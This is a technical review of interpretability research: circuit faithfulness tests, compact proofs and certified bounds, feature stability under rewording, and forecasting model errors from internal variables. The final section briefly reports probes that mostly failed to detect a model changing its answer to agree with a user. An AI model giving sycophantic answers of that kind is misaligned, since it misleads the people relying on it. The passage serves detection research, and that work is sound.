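A search over random prompts can miss rare failures, so it cannot establish the true maximum. It can support a weaker claim, such as that the divergence stays below some value on 99% of inputs. That value is the 99th percentile of the divergence. Because the 99th percentile of a sample may be lower than the true one, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add a safety margin ε. For the percentile p and n independent samples, let k be (p + ε) · n, rounded up. Their estimate is the k-th smallest divergence in the sample, and

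P(estimate ≥ true percentile) = P(Y ≤ k − 1)

Here Y is the number of samples below the true percentile, which follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p.

For example, 1,049 samples are enough for 95% confidence about the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. Here k is 1,044, so the estimate is the sixth-largest divergence. On average, about 10.5 samples lie above the true percentile. The estimate is too low only if five or fewer do, which happens about 5% of the time.

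The million unmatched pairs are not independent because they reuse the same 1,000 prompts and 1,000 donors. The researchers suggest counting them as 1,000 samples, which gives 93% confidence for the same claim. They drew the matched pairs independently, so the matched pairs support claims about much rarer cases.

Even so, the formula applies only to inputs from the sampled distribution. If a circuit fails on one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing every failure, while an attacker who can choose the prompt needs to find only one.

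### Do unrelated donors exaggerate the disagreement?

Allowing any donor increased the average divergence almost ninefold for the name circuit and about 26-fold for the greater-than circuit. This seems to be partly because the ablated components passed on the donor's answer. In eight of the ten worst name cases, the circuit's top answer was "them". That word is an odd continuation of a prompt in which Sean gives a basketball to someone, but it fits the donor, in which Samuel and Adam go to a garden and Daniel gives away a drink. Seven of the ten worst docstring cases shared one donor with a parameter called "file", and the circuit answered "file" in all seven, although the word wasn't in the prompt.

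Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend unmatched donors by arguing that the name algorithm doesn't depend on the place or object, so changing them should do no harm. Such donors fairly test the claim that the circuit contains everything relevant to the answer. But Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to explain how GPT-2 chooses between two names, and unrelated donors disrupt that choice much less than they disrupt the full output. Zhang and colleagues used donors from the same template that could differ in place and object as well as in names. On prompts that the model answered correctly, the name circuit still favoured the same name as the model 91.2% of the time, compared with 99.5% under mean ablation. For the docstring circuit, which had 14 possible answers, switching from mean to resample ablation lowered agreement from 77.1% to 47.2%.

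Unrelated donors inflate the divergence if the question is how the model chooses between names, but they don't account for all of it. With matched donors, the name circuit's largest divergence was still more than 15 standard deviations above its average. The matched failures are also more damaging to the explanation, because in all ten of the worst cases the circuit's top answer was the name of the person giving the object away, the name the mechanism should suppress. In one of these cases, Jacob gives away a necklace after having fun with Stephen. GPT-2 answered "Stephen", but the circuit strongly preferred "Jacob".

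A small flaw in the greater-than circuit also shows up with matched donors but not with unmatched ones. When a period started in 1520, the model's top answer was 30, while the circuit's was 21. Both are valid, and the divergence was only 0.60, but the circuit seems to miss some of the model's bias toward round numbers.

A search over pairs of prompts and donors may therefore find unusual donors instead of difficult prompts. Testing each prompt with many donors and ranking prompts by their median divergence would help separate the two.

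Researchers also have to decide which connections to ablate. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used the strict option, which is to ablate every connection outside the circuit. A looser option keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one connection in the circuit. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the looser option can increase a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a search that uses it could miss most of the disagreements.

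### Kisses and necklaces

Of the ten worst name cases with unmatched donors, six involved a kiss or a necklace and four involved a basketball. Four of the ten use the same prompt, in which Justin gives a kiss, with different donors, so the cases are less varied than they look. But the circuit also did especially badly on kisses and necklaces when the researchers grouped all million pairs by object, and eight of the ten worst matched cases involved a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit are normally inactive but respond to romantic contexts.

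Zhang and colleagues later added object-reading heads to the circuit, which supports the idea that it was missing components. It does not necessarily support the idea that those components respond to romance, because one of the objects involved was a bone. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's data set has only eight objects, too few to separate romance from other properties that a kiss and a necklace might share.

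The researchers noticed the romantic pattern in these same results, so it is an accommodation. To turn it into a prediction, they could have people rate a hundred new objects for romantic associations, then check whether the divergence rises with the ratings when the names, place and donor stay the same.

### Moving a circuit to another version of its task

Researchers can change the task systematically instead of sampling from one template. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing features such as the number of people in the name task or whether a sentence was active or passive. They found a separate circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small and two much larger models, then tested each circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful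 than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on prompts about that object and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth. Circuits gradually became less faithful on prompts about positions further from their own. If one circuit works on another's prompts but not the reverse, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap.

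Finding the circuit on a wider mixture of prompts can hide the problem instead of fixing it. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with object-recall prompts and found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on recall. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on recall, and the one for recall alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from the two separate circuits, so its good scores don't show that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two rival circuits can even score higher on faithfulness.

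Rai and colleagues therefore automatically grouped prompts by the connections that mattered most for each one, then found a circuit for each group. The method doesn't require labels showing which variant a prompt came from. It produces hypotheses about where one circuit stops working and another takes over, which researchers can test on new prompts from each group.

### Automating the search

Other recent methods try to make circuits more robust by varying the conditions during discovery. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed random examples from the data used to find a circuit and kept only the components that the discovery method chose consistently. On image datasets that differed from the discovery data, the resulting circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. However, accuracy doesn't measure agreement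 with the model, because a circuit can be right where the model is wrong.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, automated the search for harmful ablations. They split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. For each input, their method estimates which pieces the model needs, then searches for the combination of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would change the output most. Training adjusts the pieces so that even these removals change the output little. However, the method works on given inputs and does not search for new ones where the explanation fails.

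In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) connect a small image classifier and its circuit to the same input. They then use a verifier, a program that checks mathematical claims about networks, to determine whether any slightly altered version of an image makes the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. Circuits found by testing sampled images passed this check in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the data set. An exact verifier would find a disagreement whenever one exists, but practical verifiers often rely on approximations and may fail to confirm real agreement.

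A verifier can consider infinitely many images at once because pixel values vary continuously. Text is made of discrete tokens, so a circuit and its model could agree on every small change to a prompt's numerical representation and still disagree when "basketball" is replaced with "necklace".

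## Proofs and certified bounds over every input in a set

Sampling can suggest that a failure is rare, but only a proof can rule it out for every input in a set. If the set is small enough, researchers can run the model on every input. For larger sets, they need a way to avoid running every input, which an explanation of the mechanism can provide.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward sublayers. Testing the models on all 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs showed an average accuracy of 99.92% and took about 2^47 arithmetic operations per model.

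The head attends more to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so if a sequence contains one 40, one 39 and otherwise much smaller numbers, the 40 gets about 77% of the attention.

The first shortcut uses the fact that a head outputs a weighted average. In the sequence 12, 25, 40, 7, for example, a mixture of 12 and 25 can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. So it is enough to check sequences that keep the largest and last numbers and fill the other places with copies of the largest number and one other number. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however long the sequence is.

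The shortest proofs also use the fact that the model attends more to larger numbers. In one model, attending to a wrong number could favour a wrong answer by about 43 logits. Weighted by attention, this effect falls to about 13 logits for a number one below the maximum and 1.1 for a number three below. Copying the maximum usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 logits, so the proof can assume the worst about numbers well below the maximum without checking each one. However, it has to count many sequences as errors when their second-largest number is close to the maximum.

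| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about much smaller numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. It also guarantees that the model's answer is correct on each sequence it certifies. An attacker looking for a mistake would have to search the remaining 4.7%, or about 790,000 sequences. The average model gets about 13,000 of these wrong, and the proof doesn't identify which.

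The reduction in computation grows with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, testing every input would take about 2^148 operations. The second proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### What a tight bound shows about the explanation

These theorems would hold even if the explanation were wrong. Gross and colleagues prove that their calculation gives a valid lower bound for any weights in this type of model. If a model didn't use the size of the numbers, the bound would be low but still valid.

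A bound is evidence for an explanation when it is tight and takes little compute to calculate. Tightness alone is not enough, because running every input gives a perfect bound without any understanding. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), an interview, presents the combination of tightness and low compute as a way to measure whether interpretability is working.

Gross and colleagues tested whether models that fit the explanation better have tighter bounds under the same kind of proof. If attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, a single direction should account for the whole table of attention scores. That direction was on average 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varied between models. Models with a higher ratio, and so a better fit, tended to have tighter bounds. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, the ratio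 explained 41% of the variance. An increase of 100 in the ratio went with a rise of only about 2 percentage points in the bound, relative to the model's true accuracy.

### Worst cases that cannot happen together

Short proofs lose accuracy mainly because they bound parts of the model separately. Suppose one part contributes 10 to the right answer on some inputs and 0 on others, while a second part does the reverse. Their sum is always 10, but adding the worst case of each part guarantees only 0. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the predictable share of one part into the other before taking the worst case. Without that step, the guarantee in the last row of the table would fall from 70.2% to 34.9%.

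They couldn't always find such a fix. The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. After they removed the strongest directions from each, the four matrices that remained looked like noise. In one model, the product of these changed the difference between any two attention scores by less than 1.85, which is small because the scores rise by about 7 from one number to the next. But showing this requires multiplying the matrices, the computationally heavy step that a short proof is meant to avoid.

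| How the researchers bounded the leftover error | Bound |
|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 |
| Multiply the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

Multiplying the largest stretches assumes that each matrix stretches most in the same direction as the previous one. The real matrices don't line up like this, but nobody has a short argument for why. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

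### Checking each step of a 2-SAT solver

An explanation can predict a model's outputs correctly but be wrong about the steps that produce them. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms, or conditions that a valid explanation should meet, for both the steps and the outputs. Its main example is a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true.

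Each formula has ten clauses, such as "A or not B", and up to five variables. It is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The model was right on 99.76% of test formulas. According to Palumbo and colleagues, it works in three steps:

1. The first layer turns the text into a list of clauses.
2. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under different assignments. Five variables allow 32 assignments, and each neuron responds to its own selection of them.
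3. The model answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough.

They described the neurons in two ways. In the simpler description, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, because some assignments lower a neuron's activity when they satisfy the formula.

To compare explanation and model, the researchers translate the model's activity into symbols, such as clauses, and translate symbols back into activity. The four axioms then require the following for each step, on all but a small share ε of inputs:

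- Running the explanation from the start produces the same intermediate state as the model.
- Running one step of the explanation from the model's own previous state produces the model's next state.
- Replacing everything up to that point in the model with the explanation leaves the final answer the same.
- Replacing only that step leaves the final answer the same.

The table gives 95% upper confidence limits for ε.

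| Part of the explanation | Intermediate state differs | Final answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| List of clauses | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Neurons, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Neurons, simpler description | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The clauses matched on every test formula when "A or B" counted as the same clause as "B or A", but the error rate was 84.9% when order mattered. Ignoring order is reasonable here, because the second layer behaves much the same either way. The neurons' error rate of 18.2% comes from a strict test, in which a single wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a mismatch. If the neurons erred independently, each would need to be wrong only about 0.6% of the time to produce that rate.

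The simpler description matched the neurons less well but the final answers better, so comparing outputs alone would have favoured the less accurate account of the mechanism. High agreement on outputs is also easy to achieve without studying the model, since an ordinary 2-SAT solver would match it on the 99.76% of test formulas that the model answers correctly.

The replacement results depend on how the researchers converted symbols back into neuron activations. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but gave active neurons a value of 2 when inserting the explanation's results into the model. Without this boost, the decision trees changed 24.9% of the final answers and the simpler description changed 13.5%. The explanation therefore leaves out how strongly the neurons need to activate.

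Errors can accumulate across steps, so testing each step separately isn't enough. If each of 100 steps fails on a different 1% of inputs, every step is 99% accurate, but the whole chain could fail on every input. The axioms about running the explanation from the start are meant to detect such failures.

Palumbo and colleagues checked the axioms on random formulas, so their error rates are statistical estimates, not guarantees for every formula. They derived one worst-case result from the weights, a lower bound on the attention from the second variable in a clause to that clause. The bound holds for every formula the model can receive and supports the first step of the explanation.

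### Feature overlap under rewording

In larger models, researchers usually read features from a replacement model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A transcoder reproduces the output of a feed-forward sublayer from its input using a few active features. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether the features stay the same when a sentence is reworded, using five language models with 124 million to 2.6 billion parameters.

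In each sentence they picked a target word with many meanings and changed only the words before it. The mildest change replaced one word with a synonym, and the strongest had a language model rephrase the text. They then compared the 20 most active features at the target word before and after the change:

overlap = features in both sets / features in either set

If 10 of the 20 features stay the same, the overlap is 10 / 30, or 0.33. The table shows the overlap in the worst layer of each model.

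| Model | Autoencoder, one synonym | Autoencoder, full rephrasing | Transcoder, one synonym | Transcoder, full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.37 | 0.12 | not tested | not tested |

For GPT-2's autoencoder, an overlap of 0.27 means that 8 or 9 of the 20 features remained, and 0.05 means that about 2 did.

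However, these overlaps come from a search, not from comparing actual sentences. Ladner and Althoff recorded the model's activity for the different wordings, took the lowest and highest value of each coordinate, and searched the box defined by these ranges for the point with the smallest overlap. GPT-2's activity has 768 coordinates, so the box contains many combinations that perhaps no sentence produces. Replacing one word in a real sentence could therefore change far fewer features than the table suggests. But the true minimum within the box could be even lower than the one reported, because the search may not have found it.

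### Certifying which features remain

An attack shows that the overlap can fall at least as low as the attack drove it. To prove that it can't fall below some limit, Ladner and Althoff calculated the range of values each feature can take within the box. A feature must stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value.

To illustrate the same rule with a top two, suppose feature A ranges from 5 to 7, B from 3 to 6 and C from 1 to 4. Only B can reach A's minimum of 5, so A must stay in the top two. Both A and C can exceed B's minimum of 3, so the ranges don't guarantee that B stays there. B might still be in the top two for every input, if A and C never both exceed it on the same input.

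For GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder, they could prove that only 2 or 3 of the 20 features remain. Stable features don't make an autoencoder trustworthy, since one that always activated the same features would pass this test perfectly. They therefore also calculated an upper limit on the autoencoder's error that holds for every point in the box. The error is the largest difference in any coordinate between the model's activity and the autoencoder's reconstruction.

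Both this limit and the errors that attacks found were larger in later layers, so the increase in the limit wasn't just a result of loose proofs. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of possible errors. This verification-aware training cut the certified error by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features on the original sentences from 74 to 14, even though no loss term rewarded sparsity.

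After retraining, the median limit on the error was still about 50, which is large given that the boxes typically extended only 0.69 in either direction from the original activity. For much smaller boxes, extending 0.01 in each direction, retraining raised the median limit from 11 to 30. Retraining apparently made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate near the original sentence in exchange for avoiding very large errors further away.

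Retraining did little to preserve the features, which Ladner and Althoff attribute to the model. GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of cases when one word was replaced with a synonym. If the model processes the original and reworded sentences differently, a faithful autoencoder should show different features. Comparing the feature overlap in cases where the prediction changed with the overlap in cases where it didn't would help distinguish an unstable model from an unstable explanation.

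### Obstacles in larger models

Proving properties of a neural network is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every network. Practical verifiers therefore use approximations, enclosing all the possible outputs of each layer in a simple shape that usually includes some impossible outputs too. These impossible outputs are included when calculating the next layer's shape, so the shapes can become too large to prove anything useful. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem with their four matrices.

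Ladner and Althoff avoid some of this by checking one layer at a time, which took a median of 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer on a laptop. They could even verify an autoencoder with 131,072 features for Llama 3.2 1B. But each layer's box comes from recorded activity, not from a proof about the earlier layers. To guarantee anything about the whole model, they would need to show that every layer's possible outputs fit inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small. Enlarging them would increase the certified errors, so they suggest also retraining the language model to make its activity less sensitive to rewording.

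Compact proofs face a different obstacle because they need a detailed and accurate explanation of the whole model. The 2024 proofs cover only models without feed-forward sublayers, but all the language models above have them. Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to one-layer transformers that have this sublayer and do modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock. Compact proofs also need a precise definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but hard for a request such as "summarise this article fairly".

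Also in 2026, Hadad and colleagues developed proofs for circuits in image models. They can prove that a circuit agrees with its network on altered images. They can also prove that it still agrees when the activity outside the circuit varies over a continuous range, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of ablation value. Finally, they can prove that a circuit is minimal, in several senses of having no unnecessary parts.

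For errors that look like noise, Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect instead of proving a worst case. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this kind of reasoning with prime numbers. Near e^N, about one number in N is prime, so if N is a billion, the range from e^N to e^N + 1000N should contain about 1,000 primes. Mathematicians can be confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000, even though proving it may be infeasible.

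The same reasoning works well on the four leftover matrices. A matrix's overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the sizes of the four multiply to 1,932. If their entries were independent random noise, the size of the product would be about

1,932 / √(32 × 32 × 32) ≈ 10.7

where 32 is the number of dimensions that each matrix shares with the next. The real size is about 12. Assuming independence gives nearly the right answer, whereas the worst-case calculation has to allow for 1,932.

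The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a research programme that aims to use mathematical explanations of a network, instead of verbal ones, to check that the network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. No general method for this exists yet. Christiano and colleagues propose that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they show that even simple versions of this requirement can be computationally intractable.

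An estimate of typical behaviour also gives less protection against adversarial inputs than a proof does. It assumes that small errors are unrelated unless someone has found a connection, but an attacker can search for inputs on which those errors add up.

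## Forecasting a model's errors from its internal variables

Researchers can't yet prove how a large language model will behave on every prompt, but they can try to estimate whether its answer to a particular prompt is right. These estimates are useful when checking answers takes a lot of work. They also offer another way to test an explanation of how the model reaches right answers. If the explanation is correct, the model should make more mistakes on prompts where the mechanism it describes doesn't work as usual.

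Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, mainly on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took published explanations of how models perform several tasks, used familiar prompts to locate the relevant variables in the model, and then used those variables to forecast its errors on unfamiliar prompts.

### Copying a variable into solved prompts

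Their main method is counterfactual simulation. Take a version of the name task: "Output the non-repeated name in the sentence: Then, Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a book to". On the published explanation, the model computes an intermediate variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name, and then uses it to produce the name. The method works like this:

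1. **Locate the variable.** Take pairs of familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and search for directions in its activity that carry the variable. Copying the activity along these directions from one prompt to the other should change the answer as the explanation implies. In the name task, the best place was the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12.
2. **Run the test prompt.** Record the model's answer and its activity along the located directions.
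3. **Copy the variable.** Insert that activity into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and leave the rest of their activity alone.
4. **Count the expected answers.** If they usually follow, forecast that the model's answer to the test prompt is right.

The copying step replaces the activity *a* of a familiar prompt with

new activity = a + P(t − a)

Here *t* is the activity on the test prompt, and P keeps only the part along the located directions. If the activity had two coordinates and the first held the variable, copying the variable from (−2, 7) into (3, 5) would give (−2, 5).

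Suppose the model answers the test prompt with "Anna", the name that comes first. An experimenter copies the variable from that prompt into 16 solved prompts, including one in which Carl gives something to Dana and Carl's name comes first. The model would normally answer "Dana", but with the copied variable it should answer "Carl". If the model gives the expected answer in 14 of the 16 prompts, the score is 0.875. If the test prompt produces only a weak or muddled version of the variable, fewer answers will match the expected ones.

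### Value probing and the baselines

Value probing uses the same directions but doesn't change anything inside the model. Researchers train a simple classifier on correctly answered prompts to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". The forecast for a new prompt is the probability the classifier assigns to the most likely value. A reading of 97% "first" suggests that the answer is right, while 55% suggests that the variable is unclear and the answer may be wrong. This takes much less computation than counterfactual simulation, which must rerun the model for every solved prompt. Neither method needs examples of wrong answers.

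Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of forecast that don't use an explanation. The first is output confidence, the average log-probability the model assigns to the words of its answer. The second is a correctness probe, a classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. Researchers usually take that activity from the last token of the prompt, without checking whether the activity affects the answer.

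The measure of success was AUC-ROC (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Five tasks and ten shifts

The experiment covered five tasks, with two shifts for each. All the methods were fitted on familiar prompts only.

| Task | Shifts |
|---|---|
| Give the name that isn't repeated | Names in Chinese; a reworded question |
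| Decide whether a price lies between two limits | A different currency sign; typing errors |
| Name the country a city is in | A template in Japanese; unusual example cities |
| Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | Renamed options; an extra, misleading option |
| Obey an instruction to pretend not to know Harry Potter | Longer passages from the books; a reworded question |

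None of these changes should affect how to solve the task, but they lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that caused mistakes and balanced each test set so that half the answers were wrong.

On familiar prompts, counterfactual simulation had no consistent advantage, and the last-token probe did better on three of the five tasks. But on the shifted prompts, counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of the 10 cases, with an average gain of 13.84% over the earlier baselines. The next table gives one shift from each task, using the best version of output confidence and of counterfactual simulation.

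| Shift | Output confidence | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Example cities from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Extra multiple-choice option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Reworded Harry Potter question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

The currency result shows the difference most clearly. With dollar signs, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. With a different currency sign, the probe's score fell to 0.627, but counterfactual simulation's fell only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned something about the usual prompts that no longer held when one symbol changed.

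Confidence also forecast errors less well when the model made more mistakes. In the city task, Huang and colleagues gave the model two example cities from one country and varied the country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation forecast its errors about equally well (AUCs of 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence fell to 0.739, while the AUC for counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

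Part of the advantage comes from probing the located variables. An ordinary correctness probe trained on them scored 0.806 on Chinese names, compared with 0.607 for the probe at the last token. Copying the variable increased the advantage much further. Value probing was less consistent, scoring 0.777 on the changed currency sign but only 0.611 on Chinese names.

The 0.997 for the name task may be less impressive than it looks. To know which answer should follow the copying step, the experimenter needs a value for the variable on the test prompt. That value generally comes from the model's own answer, but for this task Huang and colleagues say it can come from either the answer or the prompt. Anyone who works it out from the prompt already knows the right name and could compare it with the model's answer. The results for prices and cities are less open to this doubt.

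Huang and colleagues also tried the city task on a few other models, using only familiar prompts. On the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, counterfactual simulation reached 0.877 and confidence 0.649. They didn't run counterfactual simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computation.

### Why multiple-choice questions gained little

Counterfactual simulation scored only 0.04 higher than confidence when MMLU questions had an extra option, and slightly lower on the usual questions (0.785 against 0.810). Huang and colleagues attribute this to how little the explanation covers. Questions about international law and abstract algebra share only their format, so the explanation describes how the model turns a choice into a letter but not how it makes the choice.

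A model that chooses the wrong option may represent that option's position as clearly as it would the right one's. Copying that representation into solved questions would then produce the expected letters, and the method would wrongly forecast a correct answer.

The same problem could affect tasks with better explanations. For example, when a sentence calls for an earlier year, GPT-2's greater-than circuit works normally but gives a wrong answer. Counterfactual simulation would probably give such an answer a high score. It is best suited to errors caused by a mechanism breaking down, and less suited to those in which an intact mechanism receives the wrong input or operates in the wrong situation.

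### Detecting a mechanism is not deducing an answer

Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the new prompt. It checks whether a known mechanism seems to be active and uses the result to assess an answer the model has already given, so it doesn't predict the output beforehand. By contrast, someone can derive the repeated-name attack on GPT-2 from the three-step algorithm without running the model on the prompt.

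This makes the method more useful for flagging likely errors than for finding adversarial inputs. Someone could use it to rank thousands of candidate prompts by how likely the model is to answer them wrongly, but couldn't use the explanation to decide which prompts to write. The method's success on shifted prompts is still evidence for the explanation, because the variables came from familiar prompts and continued to separate right answers from wrong ones after the prompts changed.

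### Later tests on computer code

Later work has only partly confirmed the advantage of causal variables. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, adapted both of Huang and colleagues' methods to programming. They had two open models write programs and then judge, with a single "Yes" or "No", whether each was correct. The verdicts were only 57% to 74% accurate when correct and incorrect programs counted equally. The researchers located the verdict inside each model and tried to forecast whether it was right.

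The table shows the average AUC after a change of programming language between Python, C++ and Java.

| Forecast | Qwen3-Coder-30B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.643 | 0.536 |
| Correctness probe | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.728 | 0.691 |
| Value probing | 0.728 | 0.646 |

For Qwen3-Coder, value probing beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). For gpt-oss, neither causal method did significantly better. No method transferred reliably between two collections of programming problems, algorithmic puzzles and practical tasks. On Qwen3-Coder, both causal methods scored below 0.5 when Campos and colleagues trained them on the puzzles and tested them on the practical tasks, while output confidence scored 0.552.

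Value probing did as well as counterfactual simulation on Qwen3-Coder under language shift, so the extra runs for simulation brought no benefit. Classifiers using the located directions scored 0.70 to 0.75 under language shift, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 for classifiers using the same number of random directions.

Much of this success came from recognising hard problems. When Campos and colleagues compared only verdicts on programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods had an AUC of about 0.62 on Qwen3-Coder, whether or not they used causal variables. The causal methods also had no advantage at forecasting whether the program was correct, rather than whether the model's verdict on it was. I think these results support a narrower claim than the original study did, namely that causal variables can make forecasts more robust, depending on the model, the shift and what is being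 forecast.

Other researchers have looked for signs of a model's errors in attribution graphs, which Lindsey and colleagues used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of written reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, summarises it in statistics such as the number of active features, and trains a classifier on these statistics to recognise faulty steps. On arithmetic, the classifier had an AUC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best baseline.

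The classifier transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on arithmetic and tested on school word problems, it scored 0.570, below the 0.626 of a baseline that used only the model's output. Training on all the tasks together raised its score on word problems to 0.706. The classifier therefore seems to have learned what errors look like in each task rather than a general sign of bad reasoning. *CodeCircuit* (2026) reports that, within a single model, the structure of such graphs correlates with the correctness of generated code in several programming languages.

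### The feature for cryptographic keys

A feature can forecast errors extremely well on one set of prompts without being related to their cause. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that GPT-2 small nearly always failed on name prompts about "the keys". To find internal signs of failure, they compared the activity of 24,576 sparse autoencoder features on 61 failures and 239 successes. The strongest sign was a feature automatically labelled as relating to cryptographic keys, which had an average activity of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes.

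This suggests an appealing story in which GPT-2 confuses ordinary keys with encryption keys and the confusion disrupts the name task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran three checks, and none of them supported it:

- Removing the feature's contribution on the 45 "keys" prompts didn't help. Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which means two right answers instead of three.
- A classifier using the model's raw activity had an AUC of 0.929, about the same as one using the 100 features most strongly associated with failure or success (0.927).
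- When they generated new prompts with four other random seeds, at least 75% of the "keys" prompts still failed each time, but this feature was never again the strongest sign of failure.

An even simpler forecast makes the point. The feature was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, which are also the numbers of failed and successful prompts that mention "the keys". Predicting failure whenever a prompt contains those words gives an AUC of

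(1 + 42/61 − 3/239) / 2 ≈ 0.838

The feature's own AUC was 0.839, so it gave almost no information about failure beyond what the prompt already showed. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi excluded the "keys" prompts, only 5 features still had a statistically significant association with failure or success, down from 146, although only 19 failures remained, which made associations harder to detect.

The failed ablation rules out only the simplest causal explanation. Several features might produce the effect together, or the disruption might happen before layer 8, where the researchers intervened. But without these checks, the high score and convincing label would have looked like an explanation of GPT-2's errors.

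### Forecasts from patterns that don't cause the answer

There is also evidence that non-causal variables can give forecasts that last, although the audit might suggest otherwise. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) studied directions in a model's activity that separate true statements from false ones. Probes trained on ordinary facts, logic, fiction and other kinds of truth transferred well to each other, but they mostly failed to detect when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. Training on all the kinds together produced a direction that worked for each of them.

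When Ying and colleagues changed the activity of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along different directions during factual questions, directions specific to one kind of truth slightly increased its preference for right answers on average, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The effects were small, and using only factual questions probably favoured the specific directions. Still, a direction that detects falsehoods well in many settings may not make the model more truthful.

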